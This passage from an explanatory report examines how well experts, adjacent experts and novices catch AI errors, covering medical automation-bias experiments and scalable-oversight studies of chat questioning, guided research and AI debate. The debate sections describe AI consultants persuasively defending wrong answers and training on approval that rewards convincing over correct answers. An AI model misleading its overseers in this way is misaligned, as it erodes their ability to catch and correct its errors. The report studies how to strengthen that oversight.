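| Primary care physicians | 13% | 22% |

Primary care physicians and dermatologists each gained nine points, so the gap between them stayed the same. With the stronger AI, primary care physicians did four points better than dermatologists without AI.

Wrong AI suggestions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points in each group, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. When the AI and all three of a physician's own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists ranked the AI's suggestion first in 10% of cases and primary care physicians did so in 14%.

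These numbers look far more reassuring than those from the chest X-rays, but that is partly because the task was so hard. A physician who is right 13% of the time has few correct answers that an AI could turn into wrong ones, and swapping one wrong diagnosis for another leaves accuracy unchanged. The procedure probably helped too, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, were told in the instructions that the AI was not perfectly accurate, and could see from the feedback when it was wrong.

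Neither group made full use of the AI. Someone who always copied the weaker version would have been right about 47% of the time, twice as often as the primary care physicians who used it. These physicians often added a correct suggestion to their list without moving it to the top, so 47% of their lists contained the right disease but only 22% had it first. They were more willing than dermatologists to change their lists, doing so in 54% of cases compared with 40%, but this did not help them judge which suggestions to rank first.

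The AI was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, but it widened the gap between primary care physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin by five points. It had no clear effect on that gap among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary care physicians know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. If so, the AI helped these adjacent experts least where their own knowledge was weakest.

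The confidence ratings are not much use, because most participants left the slider at its starting point of 50%. Among those who moved it, confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy in both groups (0.14 to 0.17). Primary care physicians said they would ask a dermatologist for a second opinion in 28% of cases, although their leading diagnosis was wrong in 86%. Some of the diseases were common and harmless, so a wrong diagnosis would not always have hurt the patient. But a clinic that relied on these physicians to refer the cases they misdiagnosed would probably have missed many of their mistakes.

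The position of one button affected accuracy about as much as the AI did. The button made the AI's suggestion the physician's leading diagnosis, and moving it from the top of the options to the bottom lowered the accuracy of AI-assisted dermatologists by 12 points and that of AI-assisted primary care physicians by seven. Differences of a few points between experiments with different screens therefore mean little.

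### Electrocardiograms and tissue samples

Machines that record electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity, usually suggest a diagnosis. Physicians who are not cardiologists check these suggestions every day. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined the records of 988 primary care patients in a Swedish region for whom the software had reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Primary care physicians failed to correct 36 of these errors, or about 40%, and 12 patients were inappropriately given blood thinners.

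This study complements the experiments well because it involved real patients and a realistic error rate of 9%. But cardiologists might have missed some of the same errors, so the 40% does not measure how much worse the physicians did because they came from a neighbouring field. Nor were they necessarily better overseers than the internists in the X-ray experiment, who accepted about 62% of wrong diagnoses, because the errors the physicians reviewed may have been easier to see.

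*The role of computerized diagnostic proposals* compared 15 cardiology fellows (qualified physicians training as cardiologists) with 15 fellows from other branches of internal medicine on interpreting 100 ECGs. They worked without a suggested diagnosis, with a single suggestion that was deliberately wrong half the time, or with four suggestions to choose from. A single wrong suggestion lowered accuracy, while a choice of four improved it. The four suggestions may have helped because the physicians could not simply accept them.

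A larger study, *Impact of computer interpreted ECGs*, had 892 participants, including 123 cardiology fellows, 44 primary care physicians and 137 medical students. They read 30 ECGs unaided, then the same 30 with a computer's report, and rated their confidence each time. Any improvement could come partly from seeing each ECG twice. The participants nearly cover all three kinds of overseer, but the medical students already know too much to be novices.

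Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, are another natural group to compare, since one who specialises in breast tissue may have to check an AI's reading of a liver sample. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, mentions an experiment in which an AI assistant improved pathology readings overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. A pathologist working outside her subspecialty presumably finds more cases hard, so she may be more likely than a specialist to follow wrong suggestions.

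### Adjacent expertise and seniority

A junior radiologist and an experienced internist may make as many mistakes as each other on chest films, but over the next five years the radiologist will read them constantly, while the internist may get very little practice. Studies that compare junior and senior members of one specialty therefore do not show what happens when someone comes from a neighbouring specialty.

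Two of the experiments already described support this distinction. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate, but years of experience made no clear difference among the internists and emergency physicians. In the skin disease experiment, dermatology residents, who were still in training, named the right disease first in 24% of cases when working without AI, compared with 27% for qualified dermatologists and 14% for primary care physicians. A few years of training in the right specialty apparently helped more than a career in a neighbouring one. But this comparison concerns unaided diagnosis, and catching an AI's errors may be different.

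Within a specialty, seniority offers some protection against wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. An apparent AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

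| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group scored 26 points higher than the least experienced, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. If all the suggestions had been right, as they were in the 2023 X-ray study, experience would have seemed to make no difference.

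The size of the damage probably does not carry over to hospitals. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and that nearly a third of the AI's suggestions in the main set were wrong, a far higher share than for systems in clinical use. The ranking of the three groups is more likely to carry over than the percentages.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar ranking in a newer experiment. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's marks were on harmless features. On those scans, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced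 readers it stayed at 19. All three groups did about equally well without AI, so testing them that way would not have shown who was easily misled. With so few readers, one or two unusual people could have produced much of the difference.

In these two experiments the AI gave a wrong rating or marked something harmless. The effect on task experts can be at least as serious when the AI misses something. Sánchez reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service judged 60 examinations. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI.

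Readiness to overrule a machine does not rise steadily with seniority. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, analysed 159,630 ECG reports from a Los Angeles hospital. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of the automated reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The analysis counted any change of wording and did not check whether it was correct, so a high rate might reflect vigilance, stubbornness or a preference for different wording.

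Such figures go out of date quickly. In the same records, physicians changed 42% of reports in 2011 and 2012 but only 18% in 2023, when the hospital was using newer versions of the software. The most likely reason is that the software improved, although physicians may also have checked less carefully as they came to trust it.

### Experienced people who reject good advice

Some evidence suggests that experience makes people too reluctant to take advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government, with 301 members of the public. Participants answered a question, received advice and could then revise their answer. The researchers measured "weight on advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes the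 guess to 148 has moved a quarter of the way, a weight of 25%. Earlier research had found an average weight of 30% to 35%.

For three of the four questions, participants forecast events in 2016 and 2017: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 cars, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack, and whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union. For the fourth, they estimated a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone saw the same advice for the forecasts, the average prediction from a forecasting tournament, but the researchers told some participants that it was an algorithm's estimate.

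Members of the public gave more weight to the advice when they believed that it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to it whichever source they were told. Their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, and about equally accurate when it was labelled as coming from forecasters. The advice was not especially good, since it put the chance of sanctions at 12% and they came two days before the end of the year. Even so, the professionals would have done better on average if they had given it more weight.

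These professionals were task experts on at most some of the questions. The researchers chose the Tesla forecast and the photograph because they expected neither group to feel expert about them. The results are averages over several questions, so they cannot show whether the professionals were as dismissive outside their field as within it. If they were, that would be more worrying for oversight by adjacent experts.

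Overconfidence is a plausible reason for their reluctance. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that overconfidence was widespread among some 2,000 national security officials and that two minutes of training significantly reduced it. But that study was not about AI advice. The public's attitudes to algorithms may also have changed since 2016, when few people had used anything like a modern chatbot.

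*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar reluctance with a language model. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort rather than just saying "good job". Everyone first took a short course on the guidelines for praise. A 2023 version of GPT-4 gave a verdict on each example, and the researchers arranged for it to be right in 16 of every 20.

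On the published averages, tutors went along with 66.0% of the AI's wrong verdicts and lay people with 74.4%. These averages include a round in which participants saw no AI verdicts. The table below separates that round from the four rounds with AI.

| Measure | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements where the AI was wrong, AI hidden | 52% | 54% |
| Wrong judgements where the AI was wrong, AI shown | 70% | 80% |
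| Wrong judgements where the AI was right, AI hidden | 25% | 22% |
| Wrong judgements where the AI was right, AI shown | 18% | 11% |
| Overall accuracy with AI | 72% | 76% |

Seeing a wrong AI verdict raised the tutors' error rate by 18 points and the lay people's by 26. More than half of the judgements on these examples were wrong even without AI, so counting every accepted error would exaggerate the AI's influence.

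The tutors rejected 30% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 18% of its right ones, while the lay people rejected 20% and 11%. Both groups had a d′ of about 0.4, so the tutors were no better than the lay people at telling wrong verdicts from right ones. They disagreed with the AI more often, and because the AI was usually right, this made them less accurate overall.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the reason was the tutors' scepticism or their confidence in their own expertise. They did not measure confidence, and the groups differed in other ways, including average age (22 for the tutors and 39 for the lay people). If the tutors thought they knew better, they were mistaken, because the two groups were about equally accurate without AI. Their tutoring experience had not made them task experts at judging praise by these guidelines, so they are better described as adjacent experts.

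This is the closest any of these studies comes to a dip. The tutors did worse than the lay people because they rejected good verdicts, not because they let more errors through, which was the expected cause.

Such a habit does more harm as AI improves. Suppose the same rates held for an AI wrong in 20 of 1,000 outputs. Tutors would catch six of the 20 errors and lay people four, but tutors would reject about 177 correct outputs and lay people about 106. An employer would prefer the tutors only if it valued catching two more errors above avoiding about 71 more needless rejections.

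The West Point cadets studied by Kahn and colleagues can also loosely count as adjacent experts. They had military training but no particular practice at telling aircraft apart by the wings and tail, and the comparison group from the public had neither. The cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as the public did and rejected right advice equally often. Unlike the tutors' results, this suggests that the cadets were better than the comparison group at telling right advice from wrong.

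The description of the adviser's testing also influenced the cadets more than the public. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. The public responded almost equally to both descriptions. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible in general, but it could not have helped the cadets here, because the experiment varied the accuracy of the advice independently of the description.

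### The studies side by side

The table also includes the IG Group experiment, which compared analysts, marketers and technologists, because it had all three kinds of overseer. Where the table gives several percentages for errors accepted, they are in the same order as the groups.

| Study | Groups compared | Was the AI or advice wrong? | Errors accepted | Overseers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
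| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | Radiologists (task experts), internists and emergency physicians (adjacent experts) | In 2 of 8 cases | About 50%, about 62% | Lower when wrong in both groups |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2023 | The same specialties | Never | Impossible to measure | Higher among radiologists |
| Groh and colleagues | Dermatologists (task experts), primary care physicians (adjacent experts) | In about half of cases, or a sixth with the stronger AI | 10%, 14% as leading diagnosis when their own were all wrong | Weakly related to accuracy in both groups |
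| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists (all in the task's own specialty) | In 12 of 40 cases | At most 80%, 75%, 55% | Recorded |
| Chen and colleagues | Tutors (adjacent experts), lay people (novices) | In 4 of 20 cases | 70%, 80% | Not measured |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets (loosely, adjacent experts), public (novices) | At random | About 8%, about 18% | Not reported |
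| Logg and colleagues | Security professionals (task or adjacent experts, depending on the question), public (novices) | Good on some questions, poor on others | Not counted | Not reported |
| IG Group experiment | Analysts (task experts), marketers (adjacent experts), technologists (novices) | Not controlled | Not counted | Not reported |

Only the IG Group experiment covers all three kinds of overseer, and its graders marked finished articles without counting missed errors. In other studies, radiologists caught more errors than internists, and cadets and tutors caught more than lay people. These findings can't be combined to show that detection rises steadily from novice to task expert, because they come from different tasks. A member of the public can learn to compare wing shapes or judge praise in a few minutes, whereas a hospital administrator can hardly begin to read a chest film. Knowing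 a neighbouring field might help with one kind of task and mislead people on the other.

In the table, only the studies of physicians recorded confidence, and none of them included novices. The claim that confidence makes adjacent experts worse overseers requires them to be surer than novices of the errors they accept, and none of these studies can show whether they are. The studies also didn't let people refer a case after seeing the AI's wrong answer. An internist who accepts a bad reading when she can only answer yes or no might have called a radiologist if she had been able to.

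The age of the studies matters more for some columns than for others. The skin disease AI and the 2023 version of GPT-4 are long out of date, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what an overseer would gain from AI today. The 2021 X-ray experiment remains more relevant, because people wrote its wrong advice and it tested whether physicians could spot a plausible mistake. Current systems may make different, perhaps subtler mistakes, but an internist still has to know where to look for escaped air.

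Researchers could fill part of the gap at little expense by giving the eight chest films and the same wrong diagnoses to a few hundred hospital administrators and asking them to rate their confidence as the physicians did. If all three groups could also send doubtful cases to a radiologist, the results would show who asks for help when they need it.

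## Helping an overseer judge what they cannot check alone

If a test shows that the internist misses errors a radiologist would catch, the hospital can try to help her before it gives the readings to someone else. In rough order of effort, it could ask her to read each film before she sees the AI's reading, let her question the AI, give her a list of points to look up, or have two AI systems argue the case in front of her. The right help depends on why she misses the errors. A hint may be enough if she never looked at the top of the lung, but if she looked there and didn't recognise escaped air, she needs the missing knowledge in a form she can check.

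### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

An overseer who commits to her own answer before seeing the AI's has to examine the evidence herself, without the AI's answer steering where she looks. She should also find it easier to admit doubt, since people say "I don't know" far less often once an AI has offered an answer. Requiring her to answer first is an example of what researchers call cognitive forcing.

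*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of what appeared to be an AI system. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened, recorded an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

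The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in earlier testing as 96%. In the experiment, its recommendations were right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture shown with each sound came from a different recording, as a further clue that the system had broken down.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Answering first did not prevent this. In the last block, people who had answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. That gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it doesn't show that answering first does harm, but nothing in the results suggests a benefit.

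People's recorded first answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so tiredness or harder sounds cannot account for the decline. After seeing the AI disagree, people changed some right answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers fell as the AI became less reliable, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 reported the AI's decline unprompted, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

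The researchers propose two possible standards for successful oversight. A person with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, the participants did worse than the AI alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI alone but worse than people without it.

Most of these participants were adjacent experts or still in training, since only about 11% worked in cardiology. The results did not change after adjusting for experience and self-rated skill at listening to hearts. But there is no separate figure for cardiologists, so we can't tell whether they would have kept their right answers. Wrong suggestions did little harm in the skin disease experiment by Groh and colleagues. Physicians in that experiment also answered first, but unlike the participants in the heart-sound experiment, they learned the right answer after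 every case.

The internist's first answers may be more useful to the hospital than to her. Suppose she correctly labels 80% of films as "normal" or "abnormal", and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the two will disagree about 26% of films. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50%, they will disagree about half. A supervisor who tracks how often they disagree could notice a breakdown that most of the physicians in the experiment did not report.

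The hospital could also send every disagreement to a radiologist, instead of letting the internist abandon a right answer. While the AI is right 90% of the time, this would mean 26 referrals per 100 films and would catch eight of the AI's ten errors. In practice it would probably catch fewer, because a faint sliver of air is hard for both the internist and the AI to see.

### Questioning the AI

An overseer who can chat with the AI can ask it to explain a term, justify a step or consider another answer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used this simple method in the first test of the sandwiching proposal, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They hired ten people through a data-labelling company. Five answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. The other five answered questions about a story of roughly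 5,000 words and had five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

People who could chat with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Their average confidence on the exam questions also rose from 54% to 80%, which took them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When the researchers combined the participants' answers into a vote weighted by confidence, the votes with the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time.

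The study was very small, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, which an overseer normally doesn't. The researchers also left out one person from each group who had done better alone than the model. This was reasonable because sandwiching requires overseers who know less than the model, but it makes the results less informative about adjacent experts, who may know a good deal.

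Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the gain. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. Hard questions probably lead to longer chats, so these figures don't show that chatting did harm, but they do suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

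A rough calculation shows how much of the gain this rule could explain. Suppose someone working alone knows 43 of 100 answers and guesses among four options on the other 57. She gets about 57 right. Bowman's model was right 57% of the time when asked directly, so if she accepted its answer whenever she didn't know, she would get about 76 right. That is almost exactly what the participants achieved, and she could do it without finding any flaws in the model's reasoning. The calculation assumes that the model does as well on the questions she can't answer as on the ones she can. It probably did somewhat worse on them, in which case the rule explains only part of the gain.

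The rule stops working as models improve. A model that is right 95% of the time makes five errors in 100 answers. About two of them fall among the 43 questions she can answer, and she corrects those. She accepts the other three because under the rule she defers where she cannot judge. Once models correctly answer every question she can, she won't catch any errors.

The rule is riskier for someone who wrongly believes she knows the answer. Suppose ten of the 43 answers she feels sure of are wrong. With the weaker model she still gets about 66 right, more than the model's 57. With the stronger model she gets about 87, fewer than the model's 95, because she corrects one or two of its errors but overrules nine or ten of its right answers. The tutors in the study by Chen and colleagues lost accuracy in much the same way, by rejecting good verdicts. A novice who realised she knew nothing would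 get 95 by always deferring to the stronger model, but she would not be overseeing it.

On the story questions, Recchia and colleagues found no link between chat length and accuracy. The rule could not have helped much there, because hardly anyone had time to learn the answers from the story. Participants found it useful to ask the model for a quotation and then search the text for it. An adjacent expert can do something similar when she knows how to check the source. The engineer reviewing the clinic's no-show model could ask the AI agent which database field each input comes from, then look up when staff fill it in. He could notice that one of the fields is empty before the appointment without knowing what leakage is, but he would need a reason to ask about the fields.

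*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, reports a larger chat experiment in which participants knew little about the subjects themselves. The researchers asked 192 members of the public four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Every question had two options, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for three of the four. Participants were right about 56% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time.

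Half the participants first read a short argument for each option, written by the model. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones that need an overseer. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

They also read the 72 chats in which someone reached the right answer although the model's own answer was wrong. In 20, the model had given the right answer during the chat. In 40, people had caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Catching contradictions takes little knowledge of the subject, so it would suit an adjacent expert, but it won't work when the model's wrong replies are consistent with each other.

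### Guided research

Recchia and colleagues next gave people much more time and internet access. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each spent several weeks answering 48 two-option questions on surgery, the two kinds of law and Lojban. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was, read an answer with reasoning from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, before giving a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

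In this arrangement, called open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers and the person then decides. About half the participants also received guidance, which consisted of six questions to research, written by the same model. In one Lojban item, participants had to choose the better translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the two options differed by a single word. The model's guidance was to look up both words, and it gave those two searches high priority.

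People with guidance were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Someone who accepted every answer from the model would have been right 75% of the time. In the first wave of participants, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave, which offered $15 for each right answer and had somewhat different instructions, the two groups did about equally well.

Poor guidance was part of the problem. Specialists reviewed the six research questions for each of the 12 items the model had got wrong. They thought at least one question per item would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer, but only 39% of all the questions would. Even among those the model had marked as high priority, only 55% would. Someone without the specialists' knowledge can't tell which of the six questions are worth spending 20 minutes on.

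More worryingly, people became, on average, more confident in the model's wrong answers after researching them. Their confidence rose less than it did for right answers, so the research was not useless. Many took a failure to find anything against the answer as evidence for it. One participant who had become surer of a wrong answer about evidence law wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." That inference is sound only if the search would have turned up any contrary evidence that existed. A lawyer can draw a conclusion from not finding an exception to a rule because she knows where it would appear, but a layperson may simply have searched in the wrong place.

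An adjacent expert's training could help or hinder her when she looks things up. An internist can read a radiology article that most people could not follow, and she knows which sources to trust. But she may also think she has searched thoroughly when she has only looked where internal medicine taught her to look. It would probably help to have a radiologist write the guidance once for each type of error, instead of having a model write it for each film. The list of errors that the internist would not recognise already contains most of what the radiologist would need to write it.

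The experiment recorded whether participants had experience with medicine, law or constructed languages. None of these had a significant effect on the probability that participants gave to the right answers. For several reasons, this is only weak evidence that adjacent expertise doesn't help.

The analysis estimated one average effect of each kind of experience across all the questions. A nurse's medical experience might help her with surgery, but it would not help with contract law or Lojban. If surgery made up a quarter of the questions and her experience raised her accuracy on them by eight points, her average would rise by only two points, which is easy to miss. People also reported their own experience, and the researchers reduced it to yes or no, so a hospital receptionist and a surgical nurse might both have counted as experienced. Because the analysis combined the model's right and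 wrong answers, experience could have helped people reject the wrong ones while making them doubt the right ones. A better test would match each person's field to each question and analyse the model's wrong answers separately.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, the same as the guided group, but their scores varied much more. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the model's answers may have moved everyone's accuracy closer to the model's, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. If so, a hospital should check whether its best internists do worse when they can see the AI's reading.

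### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers to the same question, and a person who can't settle it alone acts as judge. One AI might argue that the lungs are clear, while the other argues that air has escaped at the top of the left lung. They respond to each other over several rounds, and then the judge picks a side. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so the AI defending the true answer should usually win. If so, developers could also train AI systems to be truthful by training them to win debates.

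Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with people in the role of the AI systems. Most of these debaters came from New York University's debate team. They read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see, then argued over the answer to a question about it. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single consultant, whom the researchers had told to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with a consultant.

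Their mistakes had different causes in the two arrangements. In 52% of the mistakes with a consultant, a dishonest consultant had kept the decisive evidence from the judge. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. In 46% of the debate mistakes, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 29% the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition the judge held. In a third of the debate mistakes, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. A rule requiring one more round in those situations would be easy to add.

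When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a consultant, so debate had no clear advantage. GPT-4 was not good at arguing for wrong answers at the time, and judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer than the right one. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models made more persuasive by generating several arguments and picking the most convincing. On questions about the same kind of story, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a consultant and 60% with no help.

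An internist differs from these judges in two important ways. The judges could understand a quotation as soon as they saw it, because they lacked information rather than skill, and they knew the quotation was genuine. The nearest equivalent to a quotation on a chest film is an arrow showing where to look. Debate may help the internist a great deal if she can recognise escaped air once she looks there. Otherwise, she can only compare two confident descriptions of a shadow.

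The judges in Michael's study also began without an opinion. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. An adjacent expert often already has an opinion, sometimes a firm one.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who held mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them, and asked them to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made the arguments and cited sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a consultant left it roughly unchanged, at 61% before and 60% after. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one kept it only 49% of the time.

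People were also better calibrated after a debate, though still overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had initially held with low confidence, but only 33% of those held with high confidence. If this pattern holds for chest films, debate will help the internist least when they are sure of a wrong reading.

In the newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people, using a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to do the arguing. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. The judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, and went from 51% to 49% after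 a session with a consultant.

The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise could have come from people changing their answers largely at random. The nine-point gap between the final scores could also be due to chance in groups of this size. The results fit the earlier studies, but 58% is only modestly better than guessing.

Combining several judges' answers helped more. When the researchers pooled people's answers after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65% of the time, up from 46% before the debate. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. A hospital with three internists on duty might do better to collect their separate votes than to have them discuss the case. It should not simply replace them with AI judges, because debate did not consistently help weaker AI models and made some less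 accurate.

| Study | Who argued | Accuracy with a consultant | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Persuasive language models | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

None of these studies compared judges from a neighbouring field with complete novices. Most of the judges were closer to novices, so the table doesn't show how much debate would help an expert in a neighbouring field.

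### What debate has to beat

In every row of that table, the consultant defended the wrong answer about half the time because the researchers told it to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is also effectively dealing with a consultant. But a hospital would not buy an AI that was wrong about half its films. Its internists would be working with open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend and is usually right.

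Open consultancy is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which any oversight method had done better than open consultancy. The experiments by Rahman and Carro do not show whether one can, because their consultants also argued for assigned answers.

The figures from Rahman's study show why the choice of baseline matters. They imply that judges rejected the consultant's answer 37% of the time when it was wrong and 16% of the time when it was right. If those rates stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, and debate always left judges 70% accurate, overall accuracy would be as follows:

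| Share of AI answers that are right | Accept everything | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 85% | 85% | 77% | 70% |
| 95% | 95% | 82% | 70% |

Debate gives more accurate judgments than consultancy when the AI is right half the time, but less accurate ones when it is right 85% of the time. People would probably trust a more accurate AI more, which would raise the consultant's figures in the lower rows. Debate might become more accurate with better debaters, but we can't assume that an advantage measured when the AI is right half the time will carry over to an AI that is usually right.

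However, accepting every answer catches no errors, so overall accuracy is not all that matters. On the same assumptions, if 15 of 100 AI answers are wrong, judges would catch about 10 or 11 of the errors with debate and 5 or 6 with a consultant. They would also reject about 25 right answers with debate and 14 with a consultant. With debate, judges would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a d′ of about 1.1, compared with 0.7), but they would also be much readier to reject answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless rejection.

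An earlier study with AI judges, described by Recchia and colleagues, found much the same trade-off. Debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy overall. It helped when the AI's preferred answer was wrong but made things worse when that answer was right. A hospital might therefore use debate only for readings where an error would be dangerous, or where the internist's own first answer differs from the AI's.

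Open consultancy can also be made more demanding by training the AI to give answers and arguments that evaluators find convincing, as originally proposed. Recchia and colleagues used an ordinary model without this training, and people still failed to do better than the model. Khan's experiments suggest that such training might make judges less accurate. As the researchers selected more strongly for persuasive arguments, consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, and an AI judge became less accurate. In debates, persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, and accuracy rose.

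Training on human approval already rewards convincing answers, whether or not they are right. An internist who finds it helpful to question today's AI may find the same conversation misleading after the next update, so the hospital should repeat its test with planted errors whenever the system changes. Debate gives more protection against a persuasive AI, but that protection is limited. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate was most successful for a given gap in ability, but all four became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

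Debate also relies on the judge at the end, because it narrows a large disagreement to a smaller one that a person can settle. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such methods assume the judge will get the smaller question right, and that breaking a problem into parts helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. If the two AI systems disagree about whether the patient's breathlessness came on suddenly, the internist is the right person to decide. But if they disagree about whether a thin line at the top of the lung is the edge of a collapsed lung or a fold of skin, she needs a radiologist.

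## Dividing the checking among specialists and referring the rest

Even with good help, the internist will meet readings she cannot judge. A difficult diagnosis can involve several specialties, so the hospital may have nobody who can judge the whole output. But a cardiologist who cannot say why a patient is breathless may still be able to rule out the heart as the cause. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such judgements to measure an AI system's accuracy.

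### Estimating accuracy from what specialists rule out

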